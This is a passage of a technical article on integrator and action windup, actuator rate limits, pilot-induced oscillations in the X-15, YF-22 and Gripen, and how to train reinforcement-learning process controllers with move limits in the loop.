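An integrated error may do more harm as an input to a network than in a PI controller. After the hour at the clamp, the sum is 60 °C-minutes. A PI controller responds to it in proportion, but if training never produced a sum above 20, nobody knows how the network will respond. A recurrent network, which carries internal values from one update to the next, is harder to correct because its memory may be spread over hundreds of values, none of which is an obvious integral from which to subtract the gap.

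The third kind of memory is easy to introduce by accident. *IndustReal* (2023) describes a robot arm whose policy outputs small changes in position. The usual method adds each change to the arm's measured position, but friction and gravity left the arm short of its target. Adding each change to the last *desired* position instead works like an integral, and reduced the error on the real arm to about 2 mm. But when the arm pressed against an object, the desired position could keep moving away from the real one, so the researchers made a second version that limits the gap.

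If the column's policy raises its requested setpoint by 0.5 °C at each of 12 updates while the clamp holds the applied setpoint at 122 °C, the requested setpoint also ends up at 128 °C. Adding each increment to the applied setpoint, which the software can read back from the DCS, avoids this and keeps the benefit of the integral while the setpoint is inside the range.

An estimator, or observer, uses a model and past actions to calculate conditions that no sensor measures. Suppose an estimator on the column receives the demand of 128 °C while the loop is at 122 °C. The column is cooler than the model predicts, so the estimate includes a disturbance that is cooling it. A policy that responds to this estimate demands still more heat. In lecture notes for a course at KTH in Stockholm, Johansson warns that both controller and plant states can wind up, and presents an observer-based form of anti-windup.

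The plant can be slow to recover from time at a clamp even when the policy has no memory. If an hour at the clamp has let an impurity build up in the column, the policy will reverse its setpoint promptly, but the impurity will take time to clear.

### Learned controllers with anti-windup

The most direct design keeps the PID structure and learns its settings, including the strength of the anti-windup correction. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) treats the controller as a very small network whose four weights are the three PID gains and a factor $\rho$ that multiplies the accumulated gap between applied and demanded action. Training starts from gains that an engineer already trusts. In simulation, training changed the integral gain and $\rho$ considerably, and the controller tracked its setpoint more smoothly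 than with the starting values.

The factor $\rho$ can be learned only if the controller hits its limits during training. Otherwise the accumulated gap is always zero, so $\rho$ has no effect on the action and the update rule leaves it unchanged. Lawrence and colleagues therefore included in one of every ten episodes a setpoint large enough to push the controller into its limit. A controller trained only within its limits would go to the plant with its initial anti-windup setting. The same problem probably affects larger networks, where there is no single weight to check for it.

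Weber and colleagues left the network memoryless and put the integrator outside it. The network has two outputs for each action. One goes directly to the plant, and the other goes to the integrator, whose total is added to the first. Whenever the sum exceeds the action limits, an anti-windup method called back-calculation reduces the integrator's total. They trained 550 controllers with the integrator and 550 without it on each of two simulated electrical systems. On the first, a power grid, the best controller with the integrator had about half the steady-state error of the best one without it, and was slightly better than a tuned PI controller. But results varied more from run to run with the integrator, and on the second system, an electric motor, the typical controller did slightly worse with it than without. These comparisons test the integrator and back-calculation together, so they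 do not show how much back-calculation contributed.

In *Advanced control based on Recurrent Neural Networks*, D'Amico, Farina and Panzani (2021) controlled a real electronic throttle, a set of four air valves driven by a motor that accepts −12 to 12 V. They fitted recurrent networks to recorded data, without RL. In their main design, an integrator limited to ±3.6 V works alongside a network limited to ±8.4 V, so their total always stays within the motor's limits. Giving the integrator a larger share widens the range of voltages the controller can hold steadily, but leaves the network less for quick corrections.

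Tests without an integrator isolated the effect of the output bound on two types of network. An echo state network trained with a bounded output tracked well, apart from small steady errors. Trained without the bound, it fitted the recorded data about equally well (58% against 57% on the study's measure) but controlled the valves badly, because its output often exceeded the motor's limits. In principle, that output could have reached 173 million volts. A long short-term memory network trained without the bound could reach only about 20 V, and it had trouble only near one end of the valves' travel. Fit to recorded data was therefore a poor guide to how a network would behave at its limits.

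These designs mainly handle limits on range. Sarhadi (2026) observes in *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* that classical anti-windup methods have mostly neglected rate limits. He simulated the steering of an underwater vehicle whose rudder could turn at most 20° to either side, at up to 30° a second. His correction uses the difference between the rudder angle the controller demanded and the angle the rudder reached, so it handles both limits with one extra gain. He applied it to two conventional controllers. One has no integral action, but windup in a broader sense can also come from slow or unstable parts of the system.

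Without any allowance for the limits, all the controllers became unstable in this test. With the correction, the two conventional controllers tracked slightly better than an MPC that had both limits in its optimisation. The MPC moved the rudder less, and it tolerated an extra delay of 1.45 seconds, against 0.12 and 0.37 seconds for the others. That difference would matter in process plants, where delays are common. Nothing in the test was learned, and the vehicle has only one actuator. The correction needs only the demanded and applied actions, however, so engineers could fit it around a learned controller with an integrator and test it in simulation. (Rate limits also make the applied action lag behind the demand, which can itself cause oscillation.)

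### Action windup during training

A learned controller can also develop excessive demands before it reaches a plant. Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, a study mainly from Sandia National Laboratories, call this "action windup". The name is unfortunate because, unlike integral windup, which happens in a running controller and disappears once the demand has unwound, action windup develops in the network's weights during training and remains there afterward.

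Many RL methods choose each training action at random from a bell curve. The network sets the curve's mean, and the software clips the chosen action to the permitted range. Suppose the upper limit is 1 and the curve's standard deviation is 0.2. Actions of 1.1 and 1.5 both become 1 and get the same reward. If acting at the limit gives a high reward, the update rule keeps moving the mean up, even past 1, because overshooting the limit doesn't reduce the reward. With the mean at 1, half the actions still fall inside the range. At 1.6, only about one in 700 does, so training almost never tests any action except the limit.

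Williams and colleagues added a penalty on the mean to the training objective:

$$c\,\max\big(|\mu|-0.9,\;0\big)^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, on a scale where the limits are −1 and 1. The penalty is zero for a mean of 0.8 and $0.49c$ for a mean of 1.6. The software doubles $c$ when the average penalty is too high and halves it when the penalty is well below its target. In a simulated space shuttle re-entry, the aim was to travel as far in latitude as possible and still meet the required final conditions. With the penalty, the policy reached 29.96° and met those conditions in all 1,000 test runs. Without it, the policy reached 24.72° and missed them in seven runs. The mean of this second policy had drifted past the limit in several parts of the flight and never returned.

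A bounded output function does not solve the problem. With the column's $u=120+8\tanh(z)$, raising $z$ from 3 to 6 changes the setpoint by less than 0.04 °C, so $z$ can drift upwards with almost no effect on the plant. At $z=3$ the function's slope is only about 1% of its mid-range value, so training can correct the policy only very slowly. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes this slowdown in a flight controller and adds that a saturated policy reacts aggressively to small errors. On the column, such a policy might jump between 112 and 128 °C as a small error changes sign. A penalty on abrupt changes in action, combined with a filter, kept the flight controller out of saturation. Lakhani and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by rescaling the inputs to each layer of their networks.

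Both kinds of windup can appear in a plant's records as a demand that stays far beyond the limit for hours. Engineers can tell them apart offline by clearing the controller's memory and giving it the current measurements again. If the excess demand disappears, it came from accumulated state. If it returns immediately, it is part of the policy, and back-calculation will not remove it.

### Clipping changes the direction of a move

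With several MVs, a limit can also change the ratio between their moves. Suppose a policy outputs moves of 2 and 0.5, and each MV has a move limit of 0.5. Clipping each move separately gives 0.5 and 0.5, which changes the ratio from 4:1 to 1:1.

The alternative is to multiply all the moves by one factor, chosen so that the most restricted MV just meets its limit:

$$\alpha=\min\Big(1,\;\min_i\frac{d_i}{|\Delta u_i|}\Big)$$

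where $\Delta u_i$ is the demanded move of MV number $i$ and $d_i$ its limit. Here $\alpha$ is 0.25, and the moves become 0.5 and 0.125, still four to one.

The difference can decide whether a move helps or harms. In the two-by-two plant from the section on missing variables, $y_1=u_1+0.9\,u_2$ and $y_2=0.9\,u_1+u_2$, and raising $y_1$ by 1 without changing $y_2$ takes moves of 5.26 and −4.74. Suppose the first MV may move by at most 2 and the second by at most 5:

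| Method | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 5.26 | −4.74 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clip each MV | 2 | −4.74 | −2.26 | −2.94 | 19.3 |
| Scale both together | 2 | −1.80 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Recompute with the limits | 2 | −1.49 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| No move at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Clipping sends $y_1$ strongly in the wrong direction, because the large negative move no longer has a matching positive one. Scaling produces a smaller version of the change that the policy's original moves would have made. Recomputing is better still on this measure, but it needs a model of the plant. The error from clipping depends heavily on how the engineers set the limits. If both limits were 2, clipping would give moves of 2 and −2, and $y_1$ would rise by 0.2.

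If one MV is at the end of its range and the policy keeps pushing it outwards, its permitted move is zero, so scaling sets $\alpha$ to zero and stops every other MV too. Scaling also slows MVs unrelated to the restricted one. A reasonable rule is to scale strongly interacting MVs as a group, clip the others separately, and drop an MV from its group when it has no room left. The rest of the group must then work without that MV, a problem scaling cannot solve. Any integrator must also receive the gap between requested and applied moves for every MV in the group, because scaling cuts the moves even of MVs that are within their own limits.

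Speeding up a learned robot policy can make clipping much more common. In *FreeSpeed*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) took policies trained to imitate human demonstrations and changed the speed at which a robot arm carried out their actions. The simulator's arm controller clips each component of a movement separately to a fixed range. This range hardly mattered at normal speed, but when steps were merged or skipped to double the speed, 59.7% of actions exceeded it.

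Hu and colleagues widened the range to keep clipping from distorting the direction of the movements, so their results do not measure the harm clipping would have done. The largest component they recorded was 1.52 times the original bound. Scaling all components together would also have preserved the direction, but it would have shortened the movement with that component by about a third.

### Conditions the policy never met in training

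The same experiments show that a policy can fail after a change in step size even when nothing clips its actions. On ten simulated tasks, the original policies succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 46 to 61% when Hu and colleagues doubled the speed by simple methods. The policy's camera images and other observations were also less like its training data. On one task, their typical distance from that data was about 1.7 to 1.8 times the distance at normal speed.

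Slowing the arm down is closer to what a move limit does, and it also caused failures. Splitting each movement into smaller ones in the same direction reduced simulated success to 84% at half speed and 74% at 0.3 times normal speed. On a real robot tested on four tasks, success fell from 93.8% to 82.5% at half speed and 55% at one-fifth speed. One likely reason is that these policies receive the last eight observations, so slowing the arm changes their input even when the path is the same. A few of the simulated tasks, however, went better when the arm moved more slowly.

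In simulation, the same policies recovered to 90% success at both reduced speeds when the software adjusted the step size less at moments when the planned movements changed direction. At those moments, the arm was often grasping or placing something.

A robot arm that imitates people differs greatly from a distillation column controlled by reinforcement learning, and a move limit shortens only the large moves, whereas this slowdown shortened all of them. Still, the results are evidence against the common assumption that a slower policy must be safer. On the column, a policy that receives its last eight temperatures may have trained only on records in which an error shrank soon after it acted. An hour at the clamp gives it eight equal errors in a row and no response to its commands. Back-calculation would not help, because the policy may have no integral to correct. The policy needs to be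 trained with the limits in place, on data that includes such records.

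## How rate limits cause oscillation

A move limit delays the applied action as well as reducing it. When the controller's demand rises faster than the limit allows, the applied value falls behind. When the demand reverses, the applied value keeps rising until the two meet. In a heating loop, for example, the heat supplied to the plant continues to increase for a while after the demand has started to fall. If this lasts long enough in each cycle, the corrections amplify the disturbance they were meant to remove.

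### What a limiter does to a sine wave

Suppose the demand swings by $A$ on either side of its average, following a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ (2π divided by the period), and the limiter allows a maximum rate $R$. The demand changes fastest as it passes through its average, at a rate of $A\omega$. If $A\omega$ is below $R$, the limiter has no effect. If $A\omega$ is well above $R$, the applied value always moves at the full rate, up while the demand is above it and down while the demand is below it, so it follows a triangle wave.

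In half a cycle, which lasts $\pi/\omega$, the triangle climbs from its lowest point to its highest, a distance of $\pi R/\omega$. Its peak $B$ is half of that:

$$B=\frac{\pi R}{2\omega}$$

A triangle wave contains a sine wave of the same frequency, with $8/\pi^2$ of the triangle's peak. Dividing this by $A$ gives the limiter's gain:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{8}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{\pi R}{2\omega A}=\frac{4R}{\pi A\omega}$$

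The triangle turns at the top when the demand, already falling, comes down to meet it. At an angle $\varphi$ past its own peak the demand is $A\cos\varphi$. Setting this equal to $B$ gives the phase lag:

$$\varphi=\arccos\left(\frac{\pi R}{2A\omega}\right)$$

In *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, Klyde and Mitchell derive the same two formulas and treat the lag as the more important effect. The formulas apply when the demand's steepest rate exceeds about 1.86 times the limit. At 1 to 1.86 times the limit, the applied value still follows the demand for part of each cycle, and the lag rises from zero to about 32°.

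On the invented column, the move limit of 0.5 °C per five-minute update is 0.1 °C a minute. For demands that swing once every 60 minutes, it has these effects:

| Demanded swing, either way (°C) | Steepest rate (°C per minute) | Gain | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 41°, or 7 minutes |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 68°, or 11 minutes |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 79°, or 13 minutes |

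The peak $B$ doesn't depend on $A$. The last three demands all produce the same triangle wave, between 118.5 and 121.5 °C, so a larger demand from the controller delays the column's movement without increasing it. The lag approaches 90° as the demand grows, because a very large demand changes sign almost instantly and the triangle wave then takes a quarter of a cycle to return to its average.

### Stable until something large happens

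Feedback pushes against an error. A correction that arrives half a cycle (180°) late pushes the same way as the error, and if it is also strong enough, the oscillation sustains itself. A loop's phase margin is the extra lag it can take before this happens, measured at the frequency where a signal comes back the same size after one trip round the loop. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) gives a typical phase margin of 45° for the flight controls of the Gripen, a Swedish fighter aircraft.

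The 68° phase lag in the table is more than that, but the column would not necessarily oscillate. The limiter also cuts the gain to 0.30, and a weaker correction is usually less able to sustain an oscillation. Whether the added lag or the reduced gain has the larger effect depends on the loop.

A tank makes this easy to calculate. Take the small tank from the section on alarm limits, with a floor area $S$ of 10 m², and suppose that its inflow comes down a long line and arrives after a delay $\theta$ of half an hour. A controller without memory changes the inflow by $K$ m³/h for each metre of level error, and a move limit $R$ of 0.5 m³/h every five minutes (6 m³/h per hour) acts on the inflow. If the inflow has just turned round at a distance $a$ from its balanced value, working out the level up to the next turn gives the next distance $b$:

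$$b=a+2R\left(\theta-\frac{S}{K}\right)-\frac{2R^2\theta^2}{a+b}$$

The last term always shrinks the swing, but it matters less as swings get larger. If $K$ is above $S/\theta$, which is 20 here, the middle term is positive, and a large enough swing grows.

With $K$ at 25, a swing of 5 m³/h shrinks to 4.3 at the next turn, while one of 10 m³/h grows to 10.3. Swings above 7.5 m³/h grow and smaller ones shrink, so an engineer who tested the controller only with small disturbances would miss this growth. Without a move limit, swings of any size would shrink, because $K$ could go up to 31 before the loop oscillated. Lowering $K$ to 10 fixes the problem even with the limit in place, and a swing of 10 m³/h then shrinks to 2.6.

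So this loop has to be fairly close to instability before the rate limit can make it oscillate. Its phase margin is 33° with $K$ at 20 and 18° with $K$ at 25. *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience*, a chapter of a 1997 study by the US National Research Council, reaches a similar conclusion for a simple model of a pilot and an aircraft, where the jump into oscillation requires a phase margin under 20°. The Council's calculation is approximate because it replaces the triangle wave with its main sine component.

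If the tank's controller also has integral action, a large enough disturbance starts a growing oscillation no matter how cautiously the controller is tuned, unless it has some form of anti-windup.

### The X-15, the YF-22 and the Gripen

Much of the best evidence comes from aircraft. In a pilot-induced oscillation (PIO), the pilot's corrections sustain the motion they are meant to stop. The pilot is the controller, and the movable surfaces on the wings and tail are the rate-limited actuators.

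The X-15 was a rocket-powered American research aircraft. On its first flight, an unpowered glide on 8 June 1959, it began to pitch up and down severely just before landing. Klyde and Mitchell put the frequency at about 3.3 radians a second, or one cycle every 1.9 seconds, and the recorded position of the tail surface formed a triangle wave. In an analysis that left out the rate limit, the aircraft rated as easy to fly, and the frequency of instability was 5.3 radians a second, well above the observed frequency.

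Klyde and Mitchell then added a limit of 15° a second and tried demands of several sizes. A demand of 3° either way stayed below the limit, and at 6° the effect was minor. From 9° upwards the aircraft was clearly prone to PIO. By the formula above, the lag is about 38° at 9° and 62° at 15°. (The website *X-15 Adventures* gives the limit as 25° a second. It reports that engineers raised it to 35° by changing hydraulic valves, and that the problem never came back in the next 198 flights.)

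The oscillation that led to the crash of the YF-22, a prototype fighter, began with a change in the controller's gain. On 25 April 1992, the pilot raised the landing gear while climbing away from a low pass over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base. This switched the software to much more sensitive pitch commands, which its designers had not intended for low, slow flight. Full forward stick now called for four times the pitch rate it had before (Dornheim, 1992, *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash*). The aircraft pitched up and down four or five times at a height of about 40 feet and hit the runway, but the pilot escaped.

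The National Research Council reports that the tail surfaces moved at their limit of 60° a second almost throughout the oscillation, which had a frequency of 4.2 radians a second. For these values, the formula for $B$ predicts swings of 22° either way, and the flight recording shows about 20°. Dornheim puts the extra lag from the limit at 0.3 seconds, about a fifth of a cycle. In a simulator, pilots who tried to reach a new pitch angle aggressively always set off a large oscillation, while those who flew more gently had no difficulty.

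The first of the two Gripen fighters Sweden lost went into a growing pitch oscillation and crashed while landing in February 1989. Aerogrammet (1989), a Swedish newsletter, summarises the investigators' finding that the pilot moved the stick more than the designers had assumed, which used up the stability margins at the critical frequency.

The second crashed on 8 August 1993 during a display over central Stockholm, with the same pilot. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, describes how the pilot rolled out of a slow, tight turn with full right stick and the aircraft rolled further than expected. The pilot reversed the stick, and the control surfaces began to move at their maximum rate. Each response now came later than the last, so the pilot's corrections built up an oscillation in roll and pitch. About two and a half seconds after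 the roll began, nobody could have controlled the aircraft. The pilot ejected, and about 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most of them minor. The National Research Council cites an analysis in which the delay between stick and pitch response rose from under 100 milliseconds to about 800.

The board blamed an imbalance in the control system, which let the pilot command faster movement than the control surfaces could deliver. The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so its software has to move the same surfaces constantly to keep it flying. Once the pilot's commands had the surfaces moving at their maximum rate, the stabilising corrections came late too.

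Several of the board's other findings would be familiar to anyone who has commissioned a controller:

- The manufacturer, Saab, already knew that the aircraft could go out of control in this way. It had judged the margin sufficient because no pilot would normally fly like that.
- In Saab's simulator tests, pilots had to work extremely hard to keep control once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2% of the time at their rate limit.
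- Pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in real flight. One pilot's stick activity scored 7 in the simulator and 24 in the air.
- A warning light for rate limiting existed, but Saab had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms. It reached the pilot after control was lost. A few months earlier, evaluators had found the same warning distracting and suggested lowering its level or removing it.

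Saab then changed the software. Flight International describes a version with 11 filters for pitch, roll and yaw. The filters restrict the pilot's commands as the control surfaces approach their maximum rate, and they remove the delay when the pilot quickly reverses the stick.

Klyde and Mitchell conclude that rate limiting can trigger a pilot-induced oscillation or result from one, and that severe rate limiting can also occur without one.

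### Limiters that turn round on time

A phase-compensated rate limiter still limits the rate but removes most of the lag. Saab's patent, *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system*, describes one version. The software uses a filter to smooth the difference between an ordinary rate limiter's input and output, then subtracts the result from the demand before it enters the limiter. This keeps the limiter's input close to its output, so when the demand reverses, the input soon crosses the output and the applied value reverses too.

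With perfect compensation, the column's 4 °C swing would still come out as a triangle between 118.5 and 121.5 °C, with a gain of 0.30. But the triangle's peaks would coincide with those of the demand, so the lag would be zero.

Compensating a rate limiter for lag can leave the applied value temporarily offset from the demand. Suppose the demand climbs from 120 to 124 °C in ten minutes and then falls to 123 °C over the next 20. An ordinary limiter reaches 121 °C after ten minutes, keeps climbing, and meets the demand at 123 °C. A perfectly compensated limiter also reaches 121 °C, but then follows the demand downwards and ends at 120 °C, 3 °C too low. A real compensator has a filter that gradually removes this error. A faster filter removes it sooner but restores some of the lag.

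*Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) reports that such limiters recover much of the lost phase with little temporary error after rapid reversals. Hanke (1998), in *Phase compensation*, derives a simpler compensator directly from the sine-and-triangle relationship, without feedback. Kendall (2008), in *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters*, proposes limiting the side effects by leaving the compensator off until it is needed. The proposal is for large aircraft, where faster actuators would add a lot of weight and cost. Kendall suggests installing the compensator before flight tests in case of an unexpected pilot-induced oscillation.

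For a process plant, this is probably a last resort. A pilot will hardly notice a control surface that is slightly off for a second, but a column whose setpoint is 3 °C low for half an hour may make unsellable product. Plants can also usually raise the limit or slow the controller down, which aircraft designers often cannot do.

### Slow valves, cascades and late corrections

The same formulas apply to a valve. Suppose a valve takes a minute to travel its full stroke, or 1.67% a second, and the flow loop that drives it tends to oscillate with a period of ten seconds. If the demand swings 2% either way, it changes by at most 1.26% a second, and the valve keeps up. If the demand swings 20% either way, the valve delivers 0.17 of the swing with a lag of 78°. Engineers usually tune a loop with small steps, so they may not see the second case until a large disturbance such as a pump trip.

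In a cascade, a ramp on the lower loop's setpoint adds lag to the upper loop, and two ramps in series add more lag than the tighter one alone. Suppose the column's software limits the setpoint to 0.1 °C a minute and the DCS limits it to 0.05 °C a minute. The DCS limit alone would delay the 4 °C, 60-minute swing by 79°. With both limits in series, the software's output is a triangle wave that peaks 11.3 minutes after the original swing. The DCS setpoint keeps rising until the falling triangle wave meets it, 7.5 minutes later. The total lag is 113°, more than any single rate limiter can cause.

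This happens when the software counts each move from the value it last sent. If it instead reads back the applied setpoint and counts from that, its request reverses as soon as the demand crosses the applied setpoint, and the total lag drops to about 79° plus up to one update interval.

A learned supervisor trained without a move limit may respond to a persistent error by demanding more heat before the heat it has already demanded arrives. As the table showed, a larger demand produces the same setpoint movement, but later, so each increase adds to the delay. By the time the error shrinks and the policy reverses its demand, the setpoint may be several degrees from the demand and still moving in the wrong direction.

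An engineer chooses the gain $K$ in a conventional loop, but nobody chooses the slope of a learned policy, which can differ from one operating point to the next. The National Research Council analyses a similar feature in aircraft, where the stick becomes more sensitive beyond a certain deflection. If the sensitivity triples there and the loop can tolerate a 50% increase in gain, the loop starts to oscillate once the input exceeds that deflection by a third. A network can contain such a bend without anyone having designed it. Engineers can look for one offline by nudging each measurement up and down at many recorded plant states and dividing the change in demand by the change in the measurement. A saturated policy that jumps from one end of its range to the other has a very large slope, and a move limit turns its jumps into a triangle wave that lags behind them.

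### When a slow plant helps

People often defend tight move limits because the plant is slow. For a self-regulating process, they are often right. If the column takes hours to settle, a good controller doesn't need to swing its setpoint every 60 minutes. A 4 °C swing spread over six hours has a steepest rate of 0.07 °C a minute, so the limit of 0.1 °C a minute never binds. If the limit does bind during an upset, the column still settles at some steady state, and the setpoint eventually reaches the requested value.

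A rate limit can even improve control. Klyde and Mitchell describe flight tests from 1997 in which a test pilot flew a simulated aircraft that was stable without help from its software. The aircraft got a better handling score with its control surfaces limited to 20° a second than with no limit, because the limit softened its abrupt first response. The pilot could fly it with short, small inputs that seldom reached the limit.

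An integrating process is less forgiving, because the error builds up while the applied value is catching up. If the outflow of the small tank suddenly drops by $q$, the inflow needs a time $q/R$ to match it, and meanwhile the level rises by

$$\Delta h=\frac{q^2}{2SR}$$

For a drop of 3 m³/h and a limit of 6 m³/h per hour, this takes half an hour and the level rises 0.075 m. If engineers make the move limit ten times tighter as a precaution, it takes five hours and the level rises 0.75 m. The rise is proportional to the square of $q$, so with the tighter limit a drop of 6 m³/h would raise the level by 3 m, past an alarm 1 m away. The tank's slow response doesn't prevent this, because the tighter limit makes the correction even slower. These figures are the best case, since they assume a perfect controller that reacts immediately and no delay in the line.

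For an unstable process, a rate limit puts a hard ceiling on the disturbance that any controller can survive. Take a reactor whose reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. Let $T$ be its temperature error, $d$ a sudden disturbance, and $u$ the extra cooling, all in degrees, with

$$\tau\,\frac{dT}{dt}=T+d-u$$

Left alone, an error grows by a factor of 2.7 in every interval $\tau$. If the cooling starts to increase at once at the full rate $R$, solving the equation shows that the temperature comes back only if

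$$d<R\,\tau$$

With $\tau$ at 20 minutes and a limit of 0.1 °C a minute, the largest disturbance the controller can recover from is 2 °C. A disturbance of 3 °C makes the temperature run away irrecoverably, even with perfect control and unlimited cooling capacity. A five-minute delay before the cooling takes effect lowers the ceiling to about 1.6 °C. Statens haverikommission makes the corresponding point about the Gripen, that an unstable aircraft must always have some control authority left for stabilisation. On a process like this, a tight move limit is itself a hazard, and the learned controller should not interfere with the stabilising loop.

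### Comparing the limit with the rate the controller needs

Engineers can check a move limit before a trial by simulating the controller, with no move limit, against the largest disturbance they expect from plant records or a hazard study. The steepest sustained slope of the controller's output, ignoring single-step jumps from measurement noise, is the fastest rate the controller needs. They then compare the move limit with that rate.

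Suppose the worst feed change makes the column's controller raise its setpoint from 120 to 123 °C in 15 minutes, or 0.2 °C a minute, which is twice the move limit. If the demand then swings back and forth, the limiter is fully saturated, because the ratio of the demanded rate to the limit is 2, above the threshold of 1.86. The engineers can double the limit, make the controller gentler, or measure the feed change earlier so that the controller can start sooner. If they keep the limit, they should run the simulation again with the limit in place to see whether the swings die out. They should also calculate $\Delta h$ for a tank and $R\tau$ for an unstable reactor.

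This test has to use the largest disturbance, because working up from small ones can hide the problem completely. The National Research Council describes a test of the F-14, a US Navy fighter, with a backup control system that cut the maximum rate of its tail surfaces from 35 to 10° a second. The team expected trouble during refuelling in the air, so the pilot approached the tanker in stages. The aircraft handled very well until it was about 5 feet from the refuelling basket, but at contact it went into a violent oscillation that damaged the tanker's equipment. On a later flight with a similar result, the pilot's inputs tripled in the last seconds, as the task changed from holding formation to hitting a small target.

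During the trial, the DCS can count the updates at which the move limit binds. Saab's figure of 2% would be about 6 of the column's 288 daily updates, but it comes from one aircraft and is not a threshold for a distillation column. The pattern of bound updates is more informative than the count. A few in a row, all in the same direction, indicate an ordinary large move. If long runs upward alternate with long runs downward, so that the applied setpoint follows a triangle wave, the loop is already oscillating against its limit and the operator should take back control of the setpoint.

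## Training a controller with its limits in the loop

A policy trained without the plant's move limit has no chance to learn to work within it, so engineers can put the same limiter into the training simulation. They can do this in several ways, and the choice affects how well the policy learns near the limit and what it does when engineers later widen the limit.

### The last applied action as part of the state

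RL methods usually assume the Markov property, which means that the present state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. A move limit breaks this assumption if the state contains only plant measurements. Suppose the invented column gives the same readings on two occasions, but the last applied setpoint was 118.5 °C on one and 121.5 °C on the other. A demand of 122 °C then produces a setpoint of 119 °C in the first case and 122 °C in the second. A learner given only the readings treats the difference as noise and learns an average that is wrong in both cases.

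The remedy is to add the last applied action to the state:

$$\tilde{x}_t=(x_t,\;u_{t-1})$$

*Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (Liao, Yu and Yang, 2026) proves that adding the last setpoint to the state restores the Markov property, so standard training methods work again. The column's policy can then also learn that a climb of 2 °C takes four updates and has to start early. A range clamp alone does not need this addition, because the values it permits do not depend on the current setpoint.

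Anything else between the policy and the valve whose output depends on its past values raises the same problem. If the DCS ramps the setpoint again, the policy's inputs must include that ramp's current position too. The flight-control study *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* smooths a command with a filter whose next output depends on its two previous values. Adding those values to the state would have made learning harder, so the designers put the filter between two separately trained networks, neither of which has to learn through it.

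The simulated limiter should also run the same code as the plant's, at the same update interval. Otherwise the policy learns to work within a limit that differs from the plant's.

### Which action to store, and what the learner sees at the boundary

Many RL methods train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the total future reward (the negative of the cost) that follows a given action in a given state. Training uses the slope, or gradient, of this estimate to adjust the actor in the direction that raises it. If a limit makes the gradient zero, the actor stops learning there.

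The learner also records the state, action, reward and next state at each step. If the column's policy demands 123 °C and the limiter applies 120.5 °C, either temperature could be recorded as the action.

| Method | Action the learner stores | Slope at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping in the simulation | Usually the demanded action | Zero beyond the limit |
| Smooth squashing | The applied action | Small, but never zero |
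| Bounded increments | The applied action | The same as for the function that bounds the increment |
| Projection onto the permitted set | Either | Zero for outward pushes, unchanged along the boundary |
| Penalty | The action the policy sent | Points back inside |
| Safety filter during training | Either, depending on the learning method | Zero wherever many demands lead to the same applied action |

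Clipping is the simplest method to add because the policy itself does not change. If demands are clipped at 120.5 °C, every higher demand has the same result, so a critic trained on demands learns a flat estimate above that limit. Training the critic on applied actions instead leaves it with no data above 120.5 °C, so it has to extrapolate if training uses its estimate at 123 °C.

Some methods try random actions and make the ones that turn out well more likely, without using the critic's slope. They still learn from actions beyond the limit, but the signal is noisy. In the earlier example of action windup, actions of 1.1 and 1.5 earned the same reward because the limit was 1. With the mean at 0.9, the usual update would still give them different weights, 5 and 15. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, give every action above the limit the average weight of those actions,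 which is 5.7 here. They prove that this reduces the noise without changing the average update. Because the average stays the same, the method should not by itself prevent action windup.

Smooth squashing, as in the tanh output described earlier, preserves some slope everywhere. With a move limit, however, the permitted range shifts at every update, so the policy has to output a bounded change instead of a position. Liao and colleagues' method, DD-SRad, does this separately for each action:

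$$u_{\text{applied}}=u_{\text{previous}}+R\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+z^2}}$$

Here $z$ is the network's raw output. $R$ is the move limit or the distance to the end of the range in the direction of the move, whichever is smaller, so no output can exceed the move limit or leave the range. If the column is at 121.8 °C, with a move limit of 0.5 °C and a range that ends at 122 °C, $R$ is 0.2 °C for upward moves and 0.5 °C for downward ones. An output of 1 gives 121.94 °C, and an output of −1 gives 121.45 °C.

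The slope of this function also falls more slowly than that of tanh. At $z=3$ it is 3% of its value at $z=0$, compared with 1% for tanh, and at $z=6$ it is 0.4%, compared with 0.002%. Liao and colleagues add a small penalty on $z^2$ to keep the output out of the flat regions.

Projection replaces a forbidden combination of actions with the nearest permitted one. When each MV has its own limits, this is the same as clipping, but it differs when a limit involves several MVs. Suppose two heaters share a steam supply, and their combined increase may be at most 1. Requested increases of 1.2 and 0.4 become 0.9 and 0.1. Raising both requests by 0.1 leaves this result unchanged, so the learner gets no signal in that direction, but raising one request and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the result by the same amounts.

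A penalty lowers the reward when the policy moves too far. This gives the learner a clear gradient back towards the permitted region but doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay there, so the plant still needs a hard limiter.

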